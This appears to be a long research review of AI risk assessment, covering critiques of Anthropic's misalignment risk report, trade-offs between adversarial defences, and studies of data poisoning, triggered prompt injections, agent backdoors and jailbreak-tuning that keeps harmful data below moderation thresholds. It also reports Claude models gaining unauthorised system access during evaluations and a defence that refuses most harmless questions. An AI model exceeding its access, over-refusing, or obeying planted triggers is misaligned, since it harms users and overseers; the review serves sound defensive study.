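Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four checks would miss a misaligned model 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all four checks miss the model 0.3⁴ = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the model can hide well enough to defeat all of them. The chance that every check misses it becomes

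0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.7%

Improving any one check would barely change this result, but better evidence about the model's ability to hide could change it a lot. The example is an extreme case, because Anthropic's four sub-claims don't all depend equally on claim 1.

Anthropic adds up the parts of total risk, so the total is at least as large as the largest part. Under Claim 8, the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", so the total can't be "very low", however good the evidence on the first six claims. Mowshowitz makes this point against Anthropic's statement that its arguments probably still support a rating of "very low".

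Anthropic settled on "low" because of increased uncertainty, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. On 4 August, UK AISI reported another incident, involving Mythos 5. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts from UK AISI's test when it published its report ten days later, and it attached that caveat to claim 2. A safety argument should link a gap in the evidence to the claim it affects, as this one does, so that readers can see which claim might change when the evidence arrives.

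### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

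An argument from limited capabilities has a logical advantage over one from good alignment. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, its developer doesn't need to know whether it would try. To argue from good alignment, a developer has to show that the model isn't misaligned, even though a misaligned model might conceal it. Anthropic also argues from limited capabilities in support of claim 4, on the grounds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe.

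The doubt about detection is the more serious criticism. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% belief that the risk is high, and that an assessment like Anthropic's gives a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low. If it would also give that rating 60% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" rating should reduce the reader's belief only to about 14%. If it would make that mistake just 5% of the time, the belief should fall to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an assessment can reach the right conclusion and still provide little reassurance.

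Developers also have to redo an argument from limited capabilities for each more capable model, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the report's coverage date. The email company can't use such an argument at all, because any model good enough to sell as an email assistant can forward an invoice.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the evidence it described supported its conclusions, but they could not examine the systems. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during publication.

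METR had more access when it examined the report's section on automated research, which concerns AI systems speeding up AI development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, and it issued an updated review because it expected the public text to change.

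These exchanges are good evidence that written arguments are useful. The reviewers could accept a conclusion and still point to the part of the reasoning they rejected. If Anthropic had published only a misalignment score, METR would have had much less to disagree with.

### Subjective weights in arguments and scores

A sceptic might answer that the important judgements are still hidden. Anthropic gives no formula for combining two findings of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" into "very unlikely". Mowshowitz thinks "low" and "very low" have no strict definitions, and would lean towards "medium". He and Anthropic might disagree about the evidence or only about the words.

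Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence instead of checking such claims, and to publish as much of it as possible so that readers can form their own views.

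Confidentiality makes this difficult. METR followed its October review with a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses in the study that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

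Defenders of written arguments can reply that a composite score also depends on judgement, because test results don't determine how much weight each kind of attack should get. Suppose the email company is choosing between two assistants. In the same tests, prompt injections succeed 2% of the time against assistant A and 8% against B, while jailbreaks succeed 20% of the time against A and 6% against B. With equal weights, A scores 11% and B scores 7%, so B looks safer. If the company gives injections four times the weight of jailbreaks, A scores 5.6% and B scores 7.6%, so A looks safer.

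The reply is correct, but a published score is still less opaque than a written argument. If the company also publishes the separate results, anyone who dislikes the weights can change them and recalculate, which nobody can do with a phrase like "somewhat unlikely". The need for a number for every attack class is a different weakness of scores, and it matters more for data poisoning. The company has no success rate for backdoors in its assistant. If it leaves backdoors out, the score doesn't cover them, and if it enters zero, the score is misleading. In a written argument, the company can state that it has no direct test and give the 4% limit with the assumption behind it.

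The company should therefore write the argument and, wherever it can, give numerical ranges instead of words like "low". It should also publish the test results, so that a customer who expects people to approve half of the requests can redo the calculation. The numbers will still be wrong if the company's protections interfere with one another, and only experiments can show whether they do.

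## Does defending against one attack weaken defence against another?

The earliest measurements come from image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. These classifiers are very different from email assistants, but researchers can train many copies of a small one, give each a different defence and attack them all in the same ways. The standard attack is evasion, which usually means changing a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates altered pictures during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly.

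### Robustness to a union of attacks

Attackers can alter a picture in several ways, and researchers limit each with a perturbation budget. An ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") budget limits the change to any single pixel, so the attacker can change every pixel, but only slightly. An ℓ1 budget limits the total change across all pixels, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot. An ℓ2 budget, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, falls between the two.

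A classifier's union accuracy is the share of pictures on which all of these attacks fail. For example, ℓ∞ attacks might fool a classifier on three pictures out of ten, and ℓ1 attacks might also fool it on three, so its accuracy is 70% against each. Its union accuracy is also 70% if both attacks succeed on the same three pictures, but 40% if they succeed on six different ones. Testers can't calculate union accuracy from the two separate scores, so they have to record which pictures each attack succeeded on.

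### A case where a trade-off must exist

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, however it is trained. In their artificial task, each input has a label of +1 or −1, with equal probability. The classifier sees one strong clue, which matches the label most of the time, and many weak clues. Each weak clue is a random number whose average is slightly above zero if the label is +1 and slightly below if it is −1. A single weak clue is almost useless, but together they are informative.

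The ℓ∞ attacker shifts every weak clue a tiny distance, just far enough that they look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The ℓ1 attacker leaves the weak clues alone and spends the whole budget on reversing the strong clue. There are four possible cases:

| True label | Attack | Strong clue suggests | Weak clues suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | ℓ∞ | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | ℓ1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | ℓ∞ | −1 | +1 |
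| +1 | ℓ1 | −1 | +1 |

The top two rows look identical to the classifier, although their true labels differ. Suppose it answers +1 to such inputs with probability p. It is then right with probability p in the top row and 1 − p in the row below. The bottom two rows also look identical to each other. If the classifier answers +1 to those with probability q, it is right with probability 1 − q under the ℓ∞ attack and q under the ℓ1 attack. Averaging over the two labels gives

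accuracy under ℓ∞ attack = ½ (p + 1 − q)

accuracy under ℓ1 attack = ½ (1 − p + q)

The two accuracies always add up to 100%. A classifier that relies on the strong clue might score 90% against the ℓ∞ attack, but would then score 10% against the ℓ1 attack. Union accuracy can't be higher than the lower of the two, so it is at most 50%. A classifier could reach 50% by always answering +1.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations or shifts of the picture. They acknowledge that their artificial data are much simpler than real data. A real photograph may contain clues that neither attacker can reverse within the budget, in which case the proof would not apply. The size of the trade-off for classifiers on real pictures therefore has to be measured experimentally.

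### Training against three attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh tested for the trade-off on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers often treat as an easy test. They trained some classifiers against one of three kinds of attack and others against all three. The combined training used either all three altered copies of each picture or only the copy that the classifier handled worst. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test pictures that each classifier got right under attack.

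| Trained against | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ1 attacks | ℓ2 attacks | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| ℓ1 only | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 only | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three copies | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| Worst copy | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

If there were no trade-off, a single classifier could have matched the best specialist in each column and reached a union accuracy of up to 71.8%. The best combined classifier fell about 19 points short. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the shortfall for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks was about 5 points (61.1% against a possible 66.2%).

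Part of the MNIST shortfall came from a fault in the training. Most attacks on classifiers use the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Some classifiers learn to respond to a pixel only when it passes a threshold, and below that threshold the gradient doesn't help the attacker. The ℓ∞ specialist scored 78.1% against a standard gradient-based ℓ2 attack, but only 14.0% against one that doesn't need the gradient. The combined classifiers had the same fault, so during training they appeared to be learning to resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks when they were mostly learning to make the gradient useless for finding them. Testing them with gradient attacks alone would have underestimated the trade-off.

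A better training method reduced this trade-off. Tramèr and Boneh ran a complete attack of each kind and then compared the resulting images. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, compared the three kinds at every step of a single attack. Their method, multi steepest descent, tries one small step of each kind, trims each result to fit that kind's budget, keeps whichever raises the classifier's error most, and then repeats. The attack can switch between kinds at each step, so the classifier trains against a stronger attack.

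On MNIST, Maini and colleagues' classifier reached a union accuracy of 58.4%. The best older method reached 42.1% when they ran it, but Tramèr and Boneh had obtained 52.4% with the same method and budgets, so the improvement could be 16 points or 6. Some of the difference may be because the older methods were hard to tune. Training on the worst copy gave more than 40% in only a tenth of the configurations that Maini and colleagues tried.

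On CIFAR-10, union accuracy rose from 40.6% to 47.0%. The new classifier, which resists all three kinds of attack, was therefore less than 4 points below a specialist trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, which scored 50.7% against those attacks alone. On MNIST, where the weakest specialist scored 69.2% against its own kind of attack, the new classifier was still about 11 points lower. A developer who finds a trade-off between two defences should therefore check whether a better way of combining them removes it before concluding that one defence must be weakened.

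### Attacks that mix two kinds of change

Union accuracy assumes that the attacker picks one kind of attack for each picture. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who divides the budget between two kinds, for example by rotating a digit slightly and then adding a little ℓ∞ noise.

| Pictures | Kinds of attack | Accuracy when the attacker picks one | Accuracy when the attacker mixes them |
|---|---|---|---|
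| MNIST | ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

They had predicted this pattern from theory. For a classifier that adds up weighted features, they proved that an attacker who mixes ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes does no better than one who can choose either type, whereas mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations can make the attack stronger. The classifiers in the table are more complicated but behaved in roughly the same way.

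The MNIST result is good evidence for testing attacks in combination. A tester could have run both attacks separately on the same classifier, correctly calculated the union accuracy from the outcomes for every picture, and still overestimated the classifier's accuracy by 21 points. For ℓ∞ and ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, however, separate tests would have been nearly sufficient. Which combinations matter depends on how the attacks work, and in this case theory predicted the dangerous one.

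### Adversarial training and backdoors

The attacks discussed so far are all evasion attacks, which alter the input to a finished classifier. Poisoning happens earlier, during training. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that a defence against evasion can greatly affect how well poisoning works. They trained pairs of classifiers on the same poisoned data, one normally and one with adversarial training. The poisoned pictures, 5% of the total, carried a small patch as a trigger. They all came from the category the attacker wanted the classifier to choose, so their labels were correct and a person checking them would have found no mistakes.

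| Pictures | Accuracy under evasion, ordinary training | Accuracy under evasion, adversarial training | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 93.4% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 0.1% | 18.4% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

A tester who measured only evasion would have seen a large improvement on all three sets of pictures. The damage appears only in the last two columns, which a tester could not fill in without knowing the trigger.

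To find the cause, Weng and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected each classifier's answers. The adversarially trained classifier relied more on large, visible features that make sense to a person. Adversarial training discourages the classifier from using faint patterns because an evasion attacker can easily alter them. A patch that always appears with the same category is a conspicuous and reliable feature, so the classifier learns it easily.

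The paper's NeurIPS 2020 reviewers found this explanation more illuminating than a general trade-off. They suggested in their summary that robust models use different features and therefore pick up triggers that consistently appear with one category. On this narrower reading, other triggers or other kinds of adversarial training might give different results.

Later experiments bore this out. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested several kinds of adversarial training against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and a similar set with 100 categories. Besides the usual ℓ∞ training, they used spatial training, in which the simulated attacker moves pixels around instead of changing their brightness. Some of their triggers were small patches, and others altered the whole picture. On CIFAR-10 they found:

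| Trigger | ℓ∞ training | Spatial training |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | Backdoor success rises with the budget and is 100% at 12/255, then falls to nearly 0% at 16/255 | Nearly 0%, even with a small budget |
| Second picture blended faintly over the whole image | Falls from 98.5% to 4.6% at a budget of 4/255 | Little protection |

The budgets are fractions of the full brightness range. Weng and colleagues used 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and Gao and colleagues also found that ℓ∞ training made patch backdoors stronger in a range that includes this budget. Gao and colleagues call the earlier finding "incomplete" because it left out larger budgets. The larger budget solves the problem but lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, which fell to about 70% at 16/255. Spatial training stopped the patch backdoor with accuracy at about 85%.

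The difference likely arises because spatial training distorts patches, so a classifier can't rely on a patch keeping its shape. Small brightness changes barely alter a bold patch but can mask a faint pattern spread over the whole picture.

A theoretical result in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) supports the same conclusion. It concerns attackers who add a trigger to training examples and mislabel them. Manoj and Blum proved that, with enough data and under certain assumptions, adversarial training lets a developer either learn a classifier that resists the backdoor or detect that the data are corrupted. The crucial assumption is that the developer knows every trigger the attacker might use and trains against all of them. The classifier must then label clean examples correctly even when the trigger is added, so it cannot also fit the mislabelled ones, and a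 heavily poisoned dataset produces an error that training cannot remove. Ordinary ℓ∞ training with a small budget does not cover a bold patch, so the guarantee does not apply to the case in which Weng and colleagues found harm.

In practice, a developer doesn't know what the trigger will look like, so Gao and colleagues combined ℓ∞ and spatial training. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut average backdoor success from 97.2% to 2.4%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. The combination was less reliable on the dataset with 100 categories, where one blended trigger still worked 22.9% of the time.

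These results show that adversarial training can be a good defence against backdoors, but not that one classifier can resist both backdoors and evasion, because Gao and colleagues measured backdoor success and accuracy on ordinary pictures but not accuracy under evasion. The combined training used an ℓ∞ budget of only 2/255, a quarter of Weng and colleagues' budget, so it may give much less protection against evasion.

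Weng and colleagues also found that adversarial training weakened two backdoor defences that search the training data for poisoned pictures. With 5% of the ImageNet data poisoned, one of them removed no clean pictures under ordinary training, but about half the pictures it removed under adversarial training were clean. Adversarial training strengthened a third defence, which reconstructs the trigger from the finished classifier and then trains the classifier to ignore it. For a complicated trigger on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate after this defence was 39.3% with ordinary training and 1.2% with adversarial training.

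The poisoned pictures in that comparison had false labels under ordinary training and correct labels under adversarial training, so the experiment changed the attack and the training method at the same time. For all three defences, some of the difference may come from the labels rather than the training method.

### Overfitting and memorisation as common causes

Testing every defence against every attack would take a long time, so it would help to predict which pairs interact. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of research on classifiers, conjecture that most such interactions come from overfitting and memorisation. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. It memorises a particular example to the extent that its answer depends on having seen that example:

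memorisation = chance of the right answer with the example in training − chance without it

A classifier's memorisation of a picture is how much training on that picture raises its chance of labelling it correctly. If training on an unusual picture raises that chance from 40% to 95%, the memorisation is 0.55. Backdoors depend on something similar, because the model has to learn a rule that only the poisoned examples support.

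Duddu and colleagues list factors that affect overfitting and memorisation, such as the amount of training data, the number of rare examples and the model's capacity (roughly, its number of parameters). They then record how these factors relate to the effectiveness of each defence and to a model's susceptibility to each risk. Comparing the factors for a defence with those for a risk suggests whether the defence will make the risk worse. For example, adversarial training needs a model with high capacity, and poisoning also works better on such models because they can memorise more. Enlarging a model so that adversarial training works may therefore make it easier to poison.

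Manoj and Blum formalise this idea as memorisation capacity, the number of extra, irrelevant patterns that a type of model could learn while still classifying all normal data correctly. In their setting, a backdoor attack is possible exactly when the capacity for patterns containing an allowed trigger is at least one. A large neural network presumably has capacity for many extra patterns.

The survey also covers privacy and fairness. Adversarial training can make it easier to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Some owners watermark a model by training it to give unusual answers to secret inputs, so that they can recognise stolen copies. Such a watermark is essentially a backdoor, so a defence that removes backdoors probably puts watermarks at risk too.

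The framework is more useful for choosing experiments than for replacing them. It predicts the direction of an interaction but not its size. Its main summary gives one direction for each pair, with exceptions in the text, but for adversarial training and backdoors the direction depends on the trigger, the kind of perturbation and the budget.

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), which shares two authors with the survey, is a software library for running these experiments. It covers eight risks: evasion, poisoning, model theft, four kinds of privacy attack, and discrimination between groups of people. A user can train a model with a defence against one risk and then measure its exposure to another. The library measures each risk with its own metric, such as accuracy under attack for evasion and attack success rate for backdoors, and doesn't combine the results into one score. Waheed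 and colleagues reviewed 11 existing libraries and found none suitable for testing interactions across different risks.

The library is broad rather than deep by design, with only one or two attacks for most risks. It is therefore good for finding interactions that merit further study but less suitable for ruling them out, since a stronger attack might reveal an interaction that the standard attack missed, as happened with the gradient attacks on MNIST.

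A revised version extends Amulet to a language model with three billion parameters, which the researchers adapted to classify text. They test a text backdoor against a defence that deletes suspicious words, and examine how a privacy defence affects the same backdoor. Because the model only classifies text and does not refuse requests or use tools, the experiments cannot test jailbreaks or prompt injections that cause a model to misuse tools.

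### Side effects of jailbreak defences in language models

Evidence on chatbots is newer and covers a narrower question. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 jailbreak defences on six small open models from 2024. Some defences screen the user's prompt or the model's answer, some add safety instructions, and others reword the prompt or run it several times. The study measured how often each model answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones, how well it did on tests of reasoning and following instructions, and how much computing it used.

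Several defences made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Having the model paraphrase the prompt before answering raised the rate at which it answered such requests from 7.5% to 31.5% on Llama and from 11.1% to 21.0% on Gemma. Zhang and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing often preserves the harmful intent. PriorityGoal, which instructs the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness, reduced the rate from 18.1% to 7.5% on DeepSeek but raised it from 7.5% to 25.6% on Llama, so a defence that works on one model may not work on another.

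The most effective defence, Self-Defend, has the model examine the request before answering. On Mistral, it cut the share of harmful requests answered from 28% to 1%. It also made the model refuse 80.8% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, up from 0.4%. An assistant with this defence would look very safe in a test that included only harmful requests, even though customers would probably stop using it because it refused so many harmless ones.

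These are serious side effects, but they concern only usefulness, cost and one kind of misuse. The harmful requests were plain questions from a standard test set, without the disguises that jailbreaks use. A defence's results on them may therefore not show how well it would stop elaborate jailbreaks or adaptive attacks.

Zhang and colleagues did not test prompt injection or poisoning. Neither they nor the researchers who studied classifiers trained a language model to resist injected instructions and then measured whether it became easier to jailbreak. This is the evidence the email company most needs, because it is likely to defend the same assistant against both attacks.

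Training a model against prompt injection could plausibly make jailbreaks either easier or harder. The training teaches the model to ignore instructions in emails and follow those from its user and the company. If the model learns to follow its user more faithfully, jailbreaks may become easier, which would fit the tension Microsoft's red team noticed between following instructions and resisting misuse. If it learns instead that the company's instructions outrank everyone else's, jailbreaks may become harder. The effect could also differ between models, as it did with PriorityGoal.

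The company can test this by running the same jailbreaks on its assistant before and after the injection training, with everything else unchanged. The test would need to be fairly large. If the jailbreak success rate rises from 10% to 13% with 200 independent attempts on each version, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is about 3.2 percentage points, so the rise could easily be luck. About 900 attempts on each version would bring the standard error down to 1.5 points, half the size of the rise. The company should also let its testers adapt their jailbreaks to the new version.

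## Does poisoned training make later attacks on language models easier?

The attack chains that Microsoft and CAISI found in commercial products all began after training had finished. Several research teams have tested a longer chain in the laboratory, in which they poison a model's training data, complete the training as a developer might, and then attack the finished model with injections or jailbreaks. Their experiments bear on three questions, and a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the others: whether the poison makes the later attack more successful, whether tests of the finished model would reveal the poison, and whether an attacker could get it into the training data at all.

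### Poisoning that needs no secret trigger

Developers often teach a model to behave well by training it on prompts that each come with two answers, one marked as better. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, corrupted this kind of data with a method they call PoisonedAlign. They joined two unrelated requests, the way an injection joins a hostile instruction to an innocent text, and marked the answer to the second request as better. Both requests can be harmless. A model trained on enough of these examples learns to follow the second instruction instead of the first.

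The team started with 1,000 ordinary examples and added about 100 poisoned ones (10%). They trained four open models this way, and GPT-4o mini by a simpler method that shows the model only the answer to copy. They then tested injections on 49 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the model is supposed to check a text for hate speech, and the injection tells it to compare two sentences instead. The strict score counts an injection as successful only if the model does the injected task correctly and abandons the original one. The lenient score requires only that the model do the injected task correctly. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

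| Model | Strict score, clean data | Strict score, poisoned data | Lenient score, clean data | Lenient score, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Falcon (7B) | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

The lenient score is more useful to the email company, because an invoice can be stolen whether or not the assistant also writes the summary its user asked for. On that score, poisoning raised injection success by 0.07 to 0.19. More than half of Llama-3's increase on the strict score came from the model abandoning its user's task, which the user might notice.

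Poisoned training data built from one style of prompt injection also made four other styles more successful, so the models had picked up a general weakness. Their ordinary abilities barely changed. Llama-3's score went from 63.4% to 63.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 76.6% to 75.3% on school mathematics problems.

PoisonedAlign has no secret trigger, so an ordinary injection test would reveal the weakness but not its cause. The poisoned Llama-2 got a strict score of 0.39, the same as the clean Llama-3, so a tester with only the finished model would have no reason to suspect poisoning. The tester would need a copy of the same model trained on clean data for comparison.

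### A trigger that survives injection defences

Other poisoned models can resist most ordinary injections and still follow those that carry a trigger. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, poisoned 2% of the 100,000 examples they used to fine-tune three open models. They then trained the models to resist injections, as a careful developer would. The stronger of their two training methods, SecAlign, trains a model to prefer the answer to its user's instruction over the answer to the injected one. The attacks in this test aimed to get a phishing link into the model's answer. Every figure in the table comes from a poisoned model.

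| Model | Ordinary injection, no defence | Ordinary injection after SecAlign | Injection with the trigger after SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 (7B) | 100% | 0% | 97.8% |
| Mistral (7B) | 52.6% | 0% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 100% | 0% | 98.2% |

The measured gap is far wider than in the invented example of the email assistant, where 2% of ordinary attempts and 30% of triggered ones succeeded against the poisoned model. The result is also worse than a simple failure of the defence, because SecAlign stopped almost all the ordinary phishing injections a tester would have tried. A company running the same injections before and after this training would have seen their success rate on Llama-3 fall from 100% to zero.

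The trigger helped less with other goals. When the injection asked for an advertisement, SecAlign limited the triggered attack's success rate to 50% on Mistral but had no effect on the other two models. When the goal was to obtain a password that the system prompt instructed the model to keep secret, triggered injections succeeded about 60% of the time after SecAlign. The trigger added little on Mistral because ordinary injections already obtained the password more than half the time.

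The amount of poisoned data also mattered, though cutting it from 2% to 0.5% made no real difference on Qwen2. At 0.1%, or 100 examples, the triggered attack worked about 70% of the time on the undefended model, and the weaker defence, StruQ, reduced that to about 7%.

These models only answered in text, whereas Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They also planted the poison much earlier, during pretraining. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. The backdoor makes an agent download and run a program that the attacker can change at any time without altering the model again.

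The team tested two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string that the attacker must plant in something the agent reads, as in a prompt injection. The other is an ordinary-looking type of file path that already exists on the victim's machines, so the attacker doesn't have to send anything. The table shows the share of prompts on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

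| Model size | Rare string planted in material the agent reads | Ordinary file path in the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes it look more effective. If a prompt works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − 0.98^32, or 48%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure on the grounds that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times, which is fair if the attacker is willing to wait. But the measure makes their figures hard to compare with single-attempt rates like those for SecAlign.

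The column for the planted string covers the attack the email company should worry about, in which someone poisons the training data and later sends a message. That message contains only the string and no instruction, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions would find nothing. A filter that flags strange characters might catch the string, but neither filter would help with the file path.

### Poisoning that makes jailbreaks easier

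The earliest of these experiments concerned jailbreaks. In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. If the attack works, anyone who knows the word can add it to any forbidden request and get an answer without searching for a jailbreak.

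The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, its accuracy at telling harmful answers from harmless ones fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger word was present. Getting the backdoor into the finished language model was much harder and required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. The annotator can only judge answers, not write them or control the final stage of training.

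Planting a jailbreak backdoor in web text is harder still. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then gave the models ordinary safety training. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect: making the model produce gibberish, repeat its private prompt, or favour one product or false fact over another. The fourth, a jailbreak backdoor, did not survive safety training. When given the trigger, the largest model produced incoherent replies that would have been of little use to an attacker.

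Fine-tuning gives an attacker the most control. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) acted as a customer who pays to fine-tune a commercial model in order to remove its safeguards. They mixed 100 harmful examples with 4,900 harmless ones, because a harmful share above about 2% tended to trigger the companies' moderation systems. In jailbreak-tuning itself, each harmful example also contains a jailbreak, which the attacker then uses on the fine-tuned model. They attacked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, at an average cost of about $50.

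The study separates the effects of training and prompting better than most. Its harmfulness score runs from 0 for a useless answer to 1 for a specific and convincing one.

- Strong jailbreaks used on models without harmful fine-tuning scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models.
- Harmful examples without a jailbreak brought GPT-4o to about 0.35. Adding an innocent instruction about style to those examples, and to the later requests, doubled the score to 0.7 or more.
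- Jailbreaks that set the model's helpfulness against its safety training reached 0.8 or more when the model had trained on them.

A jailbreak had only part of the effect on a model that had trained on plain harmful examples, so it matters how well the training matches the later prompt. Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better in fine-tuning, although Murphy and colleagues warn that they had few data points. On two open models, 10 harmful examples in 5,000 could remove almost all refusals under some training settings.

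In these experiments, poisoning makes a model more vulnerable to attacks that resemble the poisoned examples, not to every attack. When Shao and colleagues adapted Rando and Tramèr's secret-word method to injections, the strict score on Llama-3 changed by −0.01, compared with +0.27 for PoisonedAlign. In a single example from Chen and colleagues, a poisoned Llama-3 that obeyed triggered injections still refused one that asked for harmful content, while Qwen2 complied. A company therefore can't apply a single correction for poisoning to all its other success rates.

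There is strong evidence that poisoning makes later attacks easier when the attacker controls some of the fine-tuning data. Several teams have found large effects using different methods and models. For pre-training, the evidence comes mainly from Hu and colleagues' agents, which are tiny by current standards, and from Zhang and colleagues' prompt-stealing attack, which beat a handwritten attack.

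### What tests show without the trigger

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) is one of the best-known demonstrations of a lasting backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models and then gave them clean safety training, which failed to remove the backdoors. Larger models were more likely to keep them. Other researchers have rebuilt one version of the experiment on Llama-2, and the table below shows how that model and four other poisoned systems behaved.

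| Poisoned system | Tests without the trigger | Tests with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on poisoned human feedback | Keeps its accuracy, even with 10% of comparisons poisoned | Prefers the harmful answer more often than not |
| *Sleeper Agents* design, rebuilt on Llama-2 | A helpful, honest and harmless assistant | Repeats a hostile phrase |
| Llama-3.1 with a jailbreak backdoor from fine-tuning | Refuses harmful requests | Complies with them |
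| Models poisoned to obey triggered injections | Resist ordinary phishing injections after SecAlign; knowledge scores fall by at most 0.5% | Obey about 98% of phishing injections |
| Agents poisoned in pre-training | Issue no malicious commands in a standard test of command-line tasks | Issue them on up to 92.7% of prompts within 32 attempts |

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the Llama-3.1 result and gives the full account of the 250-document experiment. The backdoored models still refused requests containing a string similar to the trigger, so a tester whose guess was close to the trigger would not have found the backdoor.

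Jailbreak-tuning fits this pattern less well. Three of the four OpenAI models in Murphy and colleagues' knowledge test did about as well after the attack as before, so that test would not have revealed the attack on them. But the main comparison always pairs a jailbreak-tuned model with the kind of jailbreak it was trained on, so it doesn't show how the model would answer a plain harmful request. A model trained on harmful examples without a jailbreak would fail an ordinary safety test, since it answers such requests directly.

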